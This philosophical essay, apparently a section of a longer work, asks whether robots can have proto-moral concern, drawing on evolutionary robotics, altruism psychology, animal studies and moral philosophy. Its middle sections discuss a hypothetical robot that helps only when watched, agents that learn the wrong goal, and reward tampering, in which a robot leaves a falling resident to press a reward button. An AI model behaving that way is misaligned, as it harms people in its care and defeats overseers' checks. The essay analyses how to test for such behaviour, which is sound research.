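Simulated robots can have descendants, if researchers copy the successful ones. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, used this to test the biologist W. D. Hamilton's explanation of how altruism can survive natural selection. His rule says that altruism spreads when:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the fitness the altruist gives up, *b* is the fitness others gain, and *r* is how closely related they are to the altruist. Relatives tend to carry the same genes, including any that cause helping, so genes for helping can spread even though each helper loses fitness.

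The researchers simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots in an arena 50 cm square, with eight food items. A robot scored by pushing an item to the white wall. Six sensors fed a neural network, and the robot's 33 "genes" set the strengths of the network's 33 connections. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels. A third determined whether the robot kept the *c* points for an item or gave *b* points to the other seven robots to split equally.

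The genes started at random values. In each generation, robots with more points had a better chance of passing on their genes, which the program then mixed and mutated to produce 1,600 new robots. The team ran this for 500 generations under 25 combinations of relatedness and cost, with 20 separate populations for each.

The researchers controlled relatedness (*r*) by cloning robots. If a group contains seven copies of one robot and one copy of another, the average chance that a robot's companion is its clone is 75%, so *r* is 0.75. Suppose that a robot earns 1 point by keeping a food item, while sharing it gives the others 4 points in total. On average, 3 of those 4 points go to the sharer's clones, which is more than the 1 point the sharer gives up, so the genes for sharing spread. If *r* is only 0.25 and keeping the item is worth 3 points, the sharer gives up 3 points and its clones gain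 only 1 on average, so the genes for keeping food spread instead.

The results matched the rule. Sharing became common wherever *r* was greater than *c/b* and rare wherever *r* was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing stayed near its starting level of about half the items but varied widely between populations, as expected if selection favoured neither option.

None of this required the robots to be concerned about each other. Their sensors could detect food, other robots and the colour of the walls, but not how many points anyone had. The robots never carried food to each other, and when one shared, the program credited the points to other robots. In one set of unrelated groups, sharing gave the others 100 times as many points as the sharer gave up, yet it almost died out. The size of the benefit made no difference unless the others carried the sharer's genes.

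MIT Technology Review (2011) reported that the robots could share food to help one of their "robo-brethren" survive into the next generation, which makes an effect of the sharing sound like its purpose. The experiment shows that selection can produce altruism, in the biological sense, in robots that cannot notice how others are doing. It doesn't show that evolved creatures cannot care about each other, since human concern for others has an evolutionary history too.

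A related study, *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, used pairs of simulated robots. Robots paired with clones evolved to help often, while robots paired with strangers hardly helped at all. The researchers then made the partner invisible to measure how much helping happened by chance. Robots from unrelated pairs helped less when they could see their partner, so they were avoiding it. This test is similar to Kitcher's comparison between company and solitude. It can show that a robot's behaviour depends on its partner, but further changes to the situation are needed to find out which features of the partner matter.

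### How psychologists test for concern

Psychologists also have trouble telling whether a person who is helpful or attentive cares about the other person or wants something else. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, illustrate this with an office story. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to Frank, who has money. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or hopes he will take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Frank can now be fairly sure that she wanted the concert, because she ignored him once she could go without him. The general method is to list the goals a person might have, and then change the situation so that she can reach one without the others.

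Daniel Batson and his colleagues applied this method to helping. In a 1981 experiment, students watched a scripted recording that they believed was a live transmission of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student to take her place.

A student might agree because she wanted Elaine's suffering to stop or because she found it unpleasant to watch. The researchers therefore told students that if they refused, they would either have to watch eight more trials or be free to leave, depending on their group. Leaving would spare the student the sight of Elaine's suffering but would not help Elaine. They also varied how much empathy the students felt by showing them a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to their own or very different.

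Someone who helps only to end her own distress should help less when she can easily leave. The students with little empathy for Elaine followed that pattern, but those with more empathy tended to help even when they could easily leave. When Batson's team made the shocks "clearly painful", the students who felt empathy also began to leave when it was easy. They may still have cared about Elaine, because a person can want to help and want even more to avoid pain.

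Leaving the room might not end the distress, though, if the student expects to go on thinking about Elaine. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could put the victim out of their minds, and people who felt more empathy still helped more. Batson's group also tested whether people help for fear of disapproval. Students read notes from Janet, a lonely newcomer, and had a chance to befriend her. In one version, sealed envelopes kept a refusal secret, and Janet would not learn that anyone had asked them. Students who felt empathy for her helped more whether or not others would know.

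The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this work impressive but not conclusive. Each experiment can rule out only the explanations it tests. A student who expects divine punishment has a selfish reason to help even when a sealed envelope keeps other people from finding out. Another student might help because a social norm requires it, which is neither selfish nor altruistic if following the norm is her ultimate aim.

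### Three robots that behave alike

The same method works on robots. In a hypothetical example, a welfare robot gives weight to how a resident fares, an approval robot gains points when bystanders look pleased, and a collision robot loses points when anything falls against it. If the resident stumbled towards any of these robots while her visitors watched, and a laundry trolley stopped the robot from backing away, it would hold out an arm and steady her.

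| Situation | Welfare robot | Approval robot | Collision robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors watching, trolley behind the robot | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| No visitors, trolley behind the robot | Helps | Doesn't help | Helps |
| Visitors watching, no trolley | Helps | Helps | Backs away |
| No visitors, no trolley | Helps | Doesn't help | Backs away |
| She drops into a chair on purpose and the visitors gasp | Carries on | Goes to her | Carries on |

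Sending the visitors away removes the robot's audience, as the envelopes did in the Janet study, and moving the trolley gives the robot an escape like the one Batson offered the people watching Elaine. A tester who makes only one of these changes will still mistake one of the other robots for the welfare robot. The chair tests the reverse case, in which the visitors are alarmed but nobody needs help.

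A tester can still misread the robot's behaviour. A robot that seeks the resident's own thanks would behave like the welfare robot in every row. To tell the two apart, the tester needs a case in which the resident has fainted and can't thank anybody. An approval robot that treats the ceiling camera as a bystander would help even in an empty corridor, as a person who believes in an all-seeing God might. If the visitors leave at dusk, the welfare robot may fail to help only because it can't see the stumble, so the tester has to keep the lighting the same.

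Robots have one advantage over students as subjects, because anyone with access to the code can look up what goes into the score if a programmer wrote it by hand. A trained neural network may have no line of code that shows this, so tests like these matter more.

By varying the circumstances enough, a tester can gather good evidence about what a robot's choices depend on. This is useful because a home that needs a robot for the night shift shouldn't buy one that helps only when people are watching. But the tests don't establish that the welfare robot is concerned about anyone. Batson and Shaw define altruism as a kind of motivation, which involves an organism's desire for some change in the world it experiences. On their account, help that comes automatically, without a goal, is neither altruistic nor egoistic.

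They also say that a creature with a goal looks for another route when something blocks the first one. A tester can check this by putting a chair between the robot and the resident, and a robot with a decent route planner will go round it. What the tester can't check this way is whether the robot experiences anything. In Batson's experiments, everyone took it for granted that the students wanted something and asked what it was. With the robot, whether it wants anything is part of the dispute. (Whether wanting the resident's good would be a *moral* motive is a separate dispute, which arises for nurses too.)

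### Does a trained robot only want reward?

Some people think they can settle the matter without tests, at least for robots that learn from rewards. They argue that such a robot maximises reward, so it wants only reward and helps the resident only to get more of it.

Training a robot with reward does not mean that the trained robot aims at reward. Reward shapes the robot's network during training, but its designers may switch the reward off when the robot starts work in a nursing home, and it will still stop for residents. The robot may never have received its reward as an input.

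Experiments confirm that what an agent learns to pursue can differ from what it is rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still headed for the end of the level. It had learned to pursue something that only coincided with the reward in training. A defender of the objection could answer that the agent did want reward but was mistaken about where to find it.

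That answer is harder to give in the case that Shah and colleagues describe in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it learned to follow an expert partner that visited them correctly. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent could observe its rewards, but it kept following the new partner and losing points, when it would have done better to stand still. Perhaps it was bad at using the information, but then reward was hardly guiding its choices.

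People also learn some of their concern for others through reward. A child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to want other children to be happy even when nobody will praise her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz call this "non-classical" altruism. They accept that selfish origins taint the desire, but still count it as altruistic because it is a desire for someone else's good. If they are right, a history of rewards doesn't by itself prevent the robot from being altruistic.

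The gap between reward and aim is a problem for designers, however, because a robot they reward for residents' welfare may learn to aim at something else. If everyone who stumbled during its training used a walking frame, the robot might learn to attend to people with walking frames and ignore a resident who stumbles without one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes learning the wrong goal from incompetence, and warns that better planning can make the problem worse, because the robot then pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

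One remedy is to train the robot on more situations in which the intended goal and its substitutes call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested a version of this in small grid worlds. Methods that favour situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result were more reliable than training on randomly varied situations, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

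Some systems may come to aim at reward after all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses reward tampering, in which a system interferes with whatever produces its reward, and treats it as a possible form of the same failure. One could test the corridor robot for this by installing a button that adds points to its reward counter and letting it learn what the button does. If the robot then leaves a stumbling resident in order to press the button, the objection is right about that robot, for much the same reason that Frank was right about Suzie.

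## The argument that proto-morality is a step towards moral agency

Suppose the corridor robot passes every test, and its choices really depend on how the residents fare. Kokkonen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, would still call it merely a machine. But he thinks such robots could be a stage on the way to machines with a morality of their own, and that engineers who skip the stage may find moral machines very hard to build later.

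### Kokkonen's case for protomoral machines

When Kokkonen proposed "protomoral machines" in 2020, he wanted to fill a gap between two discussions. One concerned the harm that present-day robots might do, and the other whether a machine could ever be genuinely moral, which was a theoretical issue about the far future. He took the evolution of human morality as a guide to what might come between. His argument has three premises:

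1. Human morality rests on older social capacities, such as empathy, reciprocity and the adoption of a community's norms.
2. Engineers can give robots capacities that do similar work.
3. New capacities develop on top of old ones, in technology as well as in living things.

He concludes that robots with such capacities are a sensible middle stage between safe tools and moral agents, and that engineers should start developing them before anyone needs a moral agent.

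In his essay for the Kone Foundation, Kokkonen reaches this view through an engineering problem. Programmers can prepare a robot for a few foreseeable situations, but a more flexible robot needs a more general ability. A rule against poking people would not stop it from hurting them in other ways, so it has to recognise what causes pain. Comparing everything it sees with a long list of morally significant situations would take too much computing. People don't do this either, but usually notice that someone is hurt before they reason about it, and save deliberation for new or complicated cases. Kokkonen therefore suggests that engineers begin with the quick, intuitive part of moral thinking.

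*Proto-Moral Machines and Value-Sensitive Design of Socio-Technical Systems* gives a reason to build proto-moral robots even if they never lead to moral agents. When a robot has a simple role in a group, designers can address the ethical worries through value-sensitive design, which means finding out what matters to the people affected and building the robot accordingly. Residents might ask, for instance, that it never enter a bathroom. A robot with much more freedom might need artificial morality. For social settings in between, Kokkonen recommends combining proto-moral capacities with value-sensitive design. In such settings, a robot that could take turns with a slow walker at a doorway would be useful.

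He doesn't claim that these robots would be genuinely moral. In the Kone Foundation essay, he says that a robot can't be responsible for what it does, because responsibility requires at least acting intentionally and being able to anticipate the consequences. He also points out that many animals have the building blocks of morality without being moral actors. He leaves open whether a machine could ever go further, and says that how to build the foundation is a difficult question. He would like engineers to work on it with moral psychologists, philosophers and experts on animals, and perhaps with science fiction writers. His second premise is therefore more a proposal for research than a report of what engineers have done.

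### Starting from pain or emotion

In *Artificial Pain*, the Osaka University roboticist Minoru Asada describes in more detail how a robot might develop moral capacities from simpler ones. The robot starts with an artificial nervous system for pain. It comes to feel others' pain through something like mirror neurons, the brain cells that respond both when we perform an action and when we see someone else perform it. It then develops empathy and compassion, followed by proto-morality. Eventually, it could become a moral being that treats others morally and may deserve moral treatment itself.

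A robot that had once trapped its own arm behind a linen trolley, for example, would see the trolley trap a resident's hand, remember what had happened to it and pull the trolley away. Asada and his colleagues had built or modelled some of the parts:

| Step | What existed | What remained a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | A soft touch sensor that distinguishes rubbing from a hammer blow | That a robot with such a sensor would feel pain |
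| Pain in others | A computer model in which watching a movement activates the commands for making it | That the same process works for pain |
| Empathy | Separate models that learn to distinguish emotions, estimate other people's emotions and express their own | That these work together and lead to compassion |
| Proto-morality and moral being | No working system | The whole step |

The sensor is a piece of silicone rubber containing a disc full of iron particles, above four printed coils. Pressing the rubber moves the disc, which changes the coils' electrical properties, and the sensor uses these changes to estimate the force in three directions. A hammer blow produces a sharper peak than a rub, so a robot can detect a dangerous impact, but so far it has only a fast measurement of force.

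In the model of mirroring, the simulated infant at first sees too poorly to distinguish its own movements from other people's, so it links both to the same motor commands. These links remain after its vision improves, which could explain how seeing an action comes to activate the commands for it. Empathy also requires some separation between self and others. *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind* (2019), Asada's journal version of the proposal, describes stages from no separation to complete separation. A robot stuck at the first stage might see the trolley trap a resident's hand and pull back its own arm.

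Asada acknowledged that robots still had to connect the location and strength of pain with its unpleasantness, recall their own pain when they saw someone else's, and choose an action that would reduce it. These steps would link the separate models into a sequence. He called the generation of moral behaviour "the story of fantasy", and in the abstract for a 2023 talk, *Robot pain is a key component for the artificial conscious mind*, he still asked whether empathy and proto-morality could emerge.

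Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada offers no empirical evidence even for the steps in which a robot feels pain and becomes aware of other people's suffering. Asada could reply that he calls the whole sequence a working hypothesis. But "pain" is also ambiguous here. Engineers can build a signal that makes a robot protect itself, and test whether the sight of an injured person triggers the same signal. A sharper peak from a touch sensor, however, is no evidence that the robot experiences pain. Whether morality requires felt pain is a further question, but a robot can help people without either kind of pain. Winfield's robot intercepted the stand-in for a human using only a simulator and a danger score.

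Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, start from emotion more generally. They propose that a moral robot needs seven competences:

- values of its own that come from the state of its body, such as its energy level and simulated hormones
- moral development through dealing with its surroundings and other agents
- social emotions, such as shame and pride
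- learning from how other people treat each other
- perceiving who caused what
- learning what its actions lead to
- working out what other people are trying to do

Their standard example has a robot watching one person hit another. The victim's cry lowers the value that the robot gives to hitting, and the robot may also come to expect trouble from the person who did it. The emotions themselves are simple. Hope and relief count as positive and fear and frustration as negative, while shame is the expectation of social punishment, much as fear is the expectation of any bad event. After each event, the robot updates its state:

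new emotional value = value of what happened − value of what the robot expected

If the corridor robot takes a resident's elbow expecting thanks worth 3 points, and she snatches her arm away, which is worth −2, the outcome is 5 points worse than expected. The robot will then be less inclined to take people by the elbow. It can learn from other people's reactions in the same way, so it doesn't have to make every mistake itself.

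But people also cry out when someone helps them. If a nurse pulls a resident back from a wet floor and the resident shouts at her, a robot that learns only from reactions will learn not to pull people back. The last three competences could correct this, because a robot that predicts the fall and recognises what the nurse is trying to do has a reason to discount the shout. They would not help if the staff behaved badly. A robot that spent its first months watching nurses ignore a resident who often calls out could learn to ignore her too.

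Balkenius and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's morality would depend on the people around it. They still call it moral because it would act consistently on its own assessments. They distinguish acting on what one thinks is right from doing what is right. They also admit that their robot couldn't be expected to learn why raising a flag upside down might be terrible, since nobody cries out in pain when it happens.

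Balkenius and colleagues write that such robots are "true moral agents" within the scope of their experience. This is a much stronger claim than any Kokkonen makes for a protomoral machine, and the robots it describes didn't exist. Other researchers had built systems that read facial expressions or learn from rewards, but Balkenius and colleagues offered a design outline and did not report a robot that combined all seven competences.

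### What animals and infants show about the origins of morality

Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that morality developed from social capacities. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as a human's. Social instincts make an animal enjoy company and sympathise with its companions. With enough memory and reflection, it could also remember a time when hunger or anger had overridden those instincts, and feel dissatisfied with what it had done. Language would then let its companions express what they expected of it.

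Darwin didn't think every such animal would arrive at human morality. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. This gives some support to Kokkonen's advice to start early, because if early instincts shape the later conscience, it matters which instincts engineers put into a robot.

The primatologist Frans de Waal described empathy, reciprocity, a sense of fairness and the ability to get along as building blocks of morality, and found parallels to all of them in other primates. In *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), he placed these at the bottom of a three-level tower. The middle level is the social pressure that makes group members behave, which other primates have to some extent. The top level is moral judgement and reasoning, which he thought largely human. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard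 replied that the top level changes what kind of thing an action is, so human morality is more than an extension of the levels beneath it.

Some of the roots of morality do not look admirable. *Morality and empathy vs empathy and morality* describes Alan Fiske's theory that morality springs from four types of social cognition. They include empathic concern for close others and tit-for-tat reciprocity, but also ranking people by power, which gives superiors control over resources and obliges them to protect those below. A designer who wants to copy the foundations of human morality has to decide whether to include ranking by power.

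Experiments with animals test whether others' distress affects behaviour in species very different from humans. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put pairs of rats that shared a cage into an arena. One rat was loose, and the other was shut in a tube that only the loose rat could open. Over repeated sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the tube's door, compared with 5 of 40 control rats, whose tube was empty or held a toy. They kept opening the door even when the trapped rat came out into a separate compartment. When a second tube held chocolate, they opened both and often left some chocolate for the other rat.

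The researchers interpreted this as empathy, but the rats might simply have wanted company. Alan Silberberg and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that the rats tested with separate compartments had already learned that opening the door brought them a companion. When Silberberg's team started with separate compartments instead, they found that whether rats opened the door depended on whether contact was possible. But Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel reported in 2020 that rats would release a cagemate from a pool of water even when they couldn't reach the cagemate afterwards.

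Another explanation is that the free rat wants to end its own discomfort. In 2016, Ben-Ami Bartal's team gave rats a drug that reduces anxiety. The drugged rats stopped freeing their cagemates but still opened the door for chocolate. The helper's own agitation seems to play a part. As with the students who watched Elaine receive shocks, though, that alone doesn't show whether the helper wants to relieve the other's distress or its own. Some ants also free nestmates from snares, and in 2012 Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues cited them to argue that rescuing a companion isn't enough to show empathy.

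The rats were also selective about which rats they helped. In a 2014 study by the same laboratory, rats freed strangers of a familiar strain but usually not strangers of an unfamiliar one, unless they had lived with a rat of that strain. A robot designer would not want to copy this selectivity, because a care robot that had it would help the residents it knew but not a new arrival who had fallen.

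In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested whether infants already distinguish those who help from those who don't. They showed babies of six and ten months a wooden shape with eyes as it tried to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the researchers offered the babies both characters, 26 of 28 reached for the helper. Balkenius and colleagues cite this as evidence that infants use an early understanding of causes to make proto-moral judgements.

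The result didn't hold up in a much larger replication that Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published in 2024. It involved 37 laboratories and included 567 infants aged roughly five to ten months. Among those who saw a climber, 49% chose the helper. In a comparison where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The laboratories replaced the original live puppet show with videos, which babies may find harder to follow. Even so, the failure to replicate makes the original result of 26 out of 28 weaker evidence for an early moral sense than it had seemed.

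Kokkonen's argument requires that human morality draw on older social capacities, which could be true even if six-month-olds had no preference between helpers and hinderers. The failed replication is a bigger problem for the idea that evaluating others comes early and easily, which Balkenius and colleagues would like to use in a robot. The rat studies make it plausible that reacting to another's distress is older than moral reasoning, though researchers still dispute what the rats want.

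Even a complete history of human morality would show only one way of becoming a moral agent. Birds evolved feathers before they could fly, but aeroplanes fly without feathers, and a robot might similarly become a moral agent without first having proto-morality.

### A copy without the animal's needs

Empathy and reciprocity developed in creatures that could starve, freeze or lose their young. None of these things can happen to the corridor robot, so one might doubt that it could have the same capacities.

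Whether the robot has any capacity for empathy depends on what one takes a capacity to be. An artificial heart contains no muscle, but it can reasonably be said to do a heart's work because it pumps blood. If the work of empathy is to let someone else's condition change what one does, a robot with a positive *w* does some of that work. If empathy requires that the other's condition matter to the helper, a positive *w* isn't enough to show empathy, because it doesn't show that anything can matter to the robot. Kokkonen's practical argument requires only the first account of empathy. His hope that the robot's capacities could grow into morality may require the second, because nobody knows how much that growth in humans depended on things mattering to them.

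Reciprocity is harder to copy. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off larger fish. It prefers their mucus, but a larger fish may swim away if bitten, so both fish do better if the wrasse eats only parasites. *Robots, Wrasse, and the Evolution of Reciprocity* (2025) objects that robotics researchers have considered giving reciprocity to social robots but have mostly ignored its evolved function of fostering cooperation. A robot that returns favours but doesn't need any itself copies only half of this arrangement. Copying it too closely would be worse, because a robot that helped only those who helped it would neglect the residents who are too ill to help in return.

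Balkenius and colleagues would give the robot internal variables that it has to keep within limits, which would act as something like needs. It would then have its own reasons to seek a charging point or avoid a knock. But a flat battery may be bad only for the nursing home, not for the robot. Needs also make the robot a less reliable helper, since it could leave a resident waiting while it recharged. Kokkonen suggests that people could ask robots to sacrifice themselves for much less serious reasons than they would need to ask a human. Such requests are easier to justify if the robots have nothing to lose.

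Adopting norms seems to depend less on bodily needs. Dorsch (2025) considers what might happen if people shaped a robot's mind through social norms, much as they shape each other's. He suggests that a robot that learned to represent mental states, including its own, and to keep up with changing norms could eventually regulate itself by them and meet criteria for moral and legal personhood. Dorsch is exploring a possibility, and he worries about achieving it, partly because such a robot would require some of the care that people have to give.

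### Must moral machines build on earlier ones?

Kokkonen's third premise relies on path dependence, the tendency of earlier choices to limit later ones. Engineers usually modify a working design instead of starting again. If care homes bought thousands of robots whose software treated people as moving obstacles, making the robots considerate later might require new sensors, training data and building maps. Recording people's reactions from the start could well be cheaper.

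But engineers can scrap a design and start again, which evolution can't do because every generation of animals has to survive. Robot constitutions are an example. Google DeepMind's researchers took a language model that could already discuss rules and connected it to a robot's camera, instead of adding a sense of right and wrong to Winfield's consequence engine. This reverses Kokkonen's order, because the robot can cite a norm before it has anything like an intuitive reaction to a person in pain. A defender of his view could point out that such models learn from text by people who have empathy and norms, and so may depend on that foundation, but even if they do, the engineers didn't have to build it first.

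The premise is therefore better as advice about risk than as a law of development. This is close to Kokkonen's own version, which says only that it may be very difficult to turn robots into moral actors if nobody has given them the right foundations. Starting early guards against this difficulty, but it also brings the danger of misuse that Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated with their aggressive robot. Whether the proto-moral stage is sensible depends on that danger and on how much anyone wants moral machines.

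### Evolving moral agents instead of designing them

Kokkonen uses evolution as a guide for designers, while Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, would leave more of the design to evolution. He argues that a moral agent needs intentional states, such as beliefs and aims, and must respond adequately to moral reasons. It must also be autonomous, since otherwise it isn't responsible for what it does. He doesn't think it needs to be conscious.

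On this account, a machine could respond to moral reasons and still not be a moral agent. Many such machines would rely on moral deference, which means following somebody else's moral judgement. More generally, Gudmunsen argues that designed systems usually lack autonomy, although he allows that some kinds of design might produce it. A protomoral robot would therefore not become a moral agent just because its designers kept improving its empathy.

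He looks instead to artificial life, the study of simulated organisms that can reproduce and change over generations. He compares bees, chimpanzees and humans to trace how people came to respond to moral reasons, then sketches how artificial organisms might evolve both this ability and autonomy. He expects the process to produce autonomous agents that respond to at least some moral reasons, even if they don't quite qualify as moral agents.

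The food-sharing robots of Waibel and colleagues show why it is difficult to evolve moral agents. The robots couldn't detect need, so selection couldn't favour those that responded to it. The researchers also decided what earned points and how the successful robots reproduced. If experimenters have to choose the conditions carefully to get moral agents, it is less clear that evolution has replaced design.

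Gudmunsen and Kokkonen also have different aims. Gudmunsen values artificial moral agents because they would have their own nature and values, and people could use this non-human perspective to correct human biases. Kokkonen wants robots to behave more in line with human ethical concerns. Gudmunsen might be interested in a robot that had concluded on its own that nursing home residents should walk unaided, but a nursing home would not want to use it.

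### Three meanings of "precursor"

Calling proto-morality a precursor of morality can mean that it is an earlier stage of morality, a component of it, or a lesser degree of it. A caterpillar is an earlier stage of a butterfly. An engine is a component of a car, but an engine on its own is not a car to any degree. Warm water, by contrast, has the same property as hot water, to a lesser degree.

Kokkonen's argument best supports the claim that proto-morality is an earlier stage than moral agency. If human morality developed from empathy and reciprocity, and engineers build later machines on earlier ones, protomoral robots could come before moral machines and make them easier to build. But this doesn't show that moral machines will come, since many social animals respond to each other's distress and not all of their descendants have become moral agents. The corridor robot may lead to a moral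 machine, or only to a better linen robot.

The argument also gives some support to the idea that proto-morality is a component of moral agency. People still rely on noticing that someone is hurt when they make moral judgements, so a machine that could notice this would have something a moral agent can use. DeBaets (2014) makes a stronger claim in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, listing empathy in action among the necessary components of a machine's moral agency, along with physical embodiment, adaptive learning and a direction towards the good. On that view, a robot with empathy but no direction towards the good would lack a necessary component, and more empathy wouldn't supply it.

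That is why a lesser degree of morality is much harder to establish. Raising *w* from 1 to 10 makes the corridor robot leave its linen more readily, but no value of *w* makes it consider whether it should. To explain human morality, Darwin adds intellect to the social instincts and de Waal adds judgement to the building blocks; neither relies on increased sympathy alone.

Even if children become moral gradually, and nobody can name the day on which it happens, that doesn't make the earliest stage a small amount of morality. An embryo gradually develops into someone who can run, but it can't yet run at all, even slowly.

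Showing that the robot is already moral to a small degree would require an account on which morality consists of responding to other people's interests, with judgement and responsibility as refinements. The corridor robot would then be slightly moral whenever *w* was above zero and its estimates were at least somewhat accurate. Neither the evolutionary history nor Kokkonen provides such an account.

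## Whether helping without reflection can be moral: the dispute about animals

Animals are the closest test case for the corridor robot because, as far as anyone can tell, many of them help each other without thinking that they ought to. A nurse can nearly always ask herself whether she is doing the right thing, so it is hard to know whether her help would still be moral if she couldn't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) describes Binti Jua, a gorilla at a zoo in Illinois. When a three-year-old boy fell into her enclosure and lost consciousness, she cradled him and kept the other gorillas away until the keepers could fetch him. The American Legion gave her a medal. IAI's *Can Animals Be Moral* describes a rhesus monkey that nearly starved after refusing food for twelve days when taking it would have given another monkey an electric shock.

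Such cases may not show concern for others. The monkey may have found the other's reaction to the shock worse than hunger. But the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick, in *Animal Morality* (2017), points out that the people in this dispute mostly agree about what animals can do and disagree about what a creature needs before its help counts as moral.

"Moral" here is the opposite of "non-moral", so a wicked motive can still count as moral. Fitzpatrick's example is a neo-Nazi, who has a morality, though an appalling one. The encyclopedia describes Duane, a chimpanzee and former alpha male who wanted a female called Lola to leave the group with him. When she didn't follow, he beat her and threw her from a tree, and she died. Anyone who credits Binti Jua with a moral motive has to consider whether Duane had one too.

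### Korsgaard on purposes and reasons

Korsgaard argued against animal morality in her reply to de Waal in *Primates and Philosophers*. She accepts that animals act on purposes. A dog digs because it wants the rabbit, and a chimpanzee may hug the loser of a fight because it wants to comfort him. But she thinks an animal cannot examine its purposes. Its attitudes are invisible to it because they are "a lens through which [the animal] sees the world", as she put it in later work quoted in Erik Nelson's *Kantian Animal Moral Psychology*. A frightened rabbit, for example, just sees the fox as something to run from.

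A person also feels drawn to do things, but she can notice the pull and ask whether it gives her a reason. Suppose a nurse is on her way to a resident she is fond of when she sees another slipping out of a chair. She can notice that fondness is drawing her onward and ask whether it justifies going to her favourite first. Once she has asked, she can't avoid answering, because walking on is also a decision. Her answer can motivate her too, so she may stop because she thinks she ought to, even though she would rather be with her favourite.

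Korsgaard calls this capacity normative self-government, and she thinks morality lies in using it properly. In a passage that Fitzpatrick quotes, she locates the essence of morality in the ability to make and act on judgements of what we ought to do, "not in altruism or the pursuit of the greater good". In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) described this capacity as a feature of the form of moral motivation and not merely of its content. Replacing an animal's wish to eat a rabbit with a wish to comfort someone changes the content of its motivation and makes it kinder, but doesn't enable it to ask whether to act on either wish.

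This is why she rejects accounts that, as Emilian Mihailov explains, define morality by a typical outcome such as sharing or reconciliation, and why she thinks the difference between people and other animals is not one of degree. Our ancestors may well have had sympathy before they had morality, but in her view that sympathy was not a lesser degree of morality. She argues that because people can do what they ought to, they have a strong obligation to treat other animals decently. She does not conclude that animals matter less.

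People seldom reflect before they help. Someone who jumps into a river after a drowning child usually hasn't asked whether she should. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Lori Gruen object that Korsgaard's approach over-intellectualises human morality, most of which consists of everyday things like making room for other drivers. Fitzpatrick replies on Korsgaard's behalf that people need only have the capacity to reflect, even if they rarely use it. The rescuer could have asked whether she should jump, and that evening she may well wonder whether she should have left her own child alone on the bank.

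Nelson makes a more technical objection to the argument, which he reconstructs as follows: rationality is necessary and sufficient for morality, animals are not rational, so animals are not moral. He thinks "rationality" changes meaning between the premises. In the first it means the freedom a person must take herself to have when deciding what to do, and in the second it means a psychological ability that scientists can look for from outside. But Kant held that everything we observe from outside, including human thought, is fully determined by causes. If observation from outside could rule out freedom in animals, it would rule it out in people too. Nelson concludes that Kantians should treat animal morality as an open question.

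His reply would also stop a Kantian from dismissing a robot merely because its behaviour has causes, but it gives no positive reason to think the robot is free.

No value of *w* would make the corridor robot meet Korsgaard's standard. The robot would have to treat its inclination to stop as something it could accept or reject, ask whether the resident's danger is a reason to stop, and stop because of the answer.

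### Kitcher on rules that repair altruism

Kitcher takes a position between de Waal and Korsgaard. He thinks altruism came before morality, and grants that other apes have sympathy and can want another's good. But their altruism is inconsistent. An ape may share with an ally on most days and then take everything when fruit is scarce. Kitcher calls such lapses altruism failures, and thinks they made the societies of our ape-like ancestors fragile.

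Fitzpatrick reports that, for Kitcher, "the ethical project" began when early humans acquired a capacity for normative guidance. They could take in a command, such as "share the meat", and apply it to themselves when their sympathy failed. Kitcher thinks this needed language. Normative guidance is less demanding than normative self-government, because someone can follow a command against her inclinations without asking whether it is a good one.

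The corridor robot can have altruism failures of a sort. It left the resident to fall once the manager had put a high enough value on the laundry. Suppose the designers now add a rule that removes "continue" from the list whenever someone within reach is about to fall. The robot will then help, however highly the manager values the laundry. The rule corrects a failure in the robot's tendency to help, which is roughly the role Kitcher gives to norms.

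But this rule covers only the failure that its designers noticed. A robot with normative guidance would have to apply a general command to its own conduct in cases nobody had listed. If its software recognised only stumbles, and it had been passing residents who slid slowly out of wheelchairs, it would need to see that "help anyone in danger" applied to them too. A language model with a written constitution might manage this. It would still differ from Kitcher's early humans, who needed their rules to live with each other, because the robot has no society of its own that would break up if it ignored the residents.

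### Rowlands on acting for reasons without examining them

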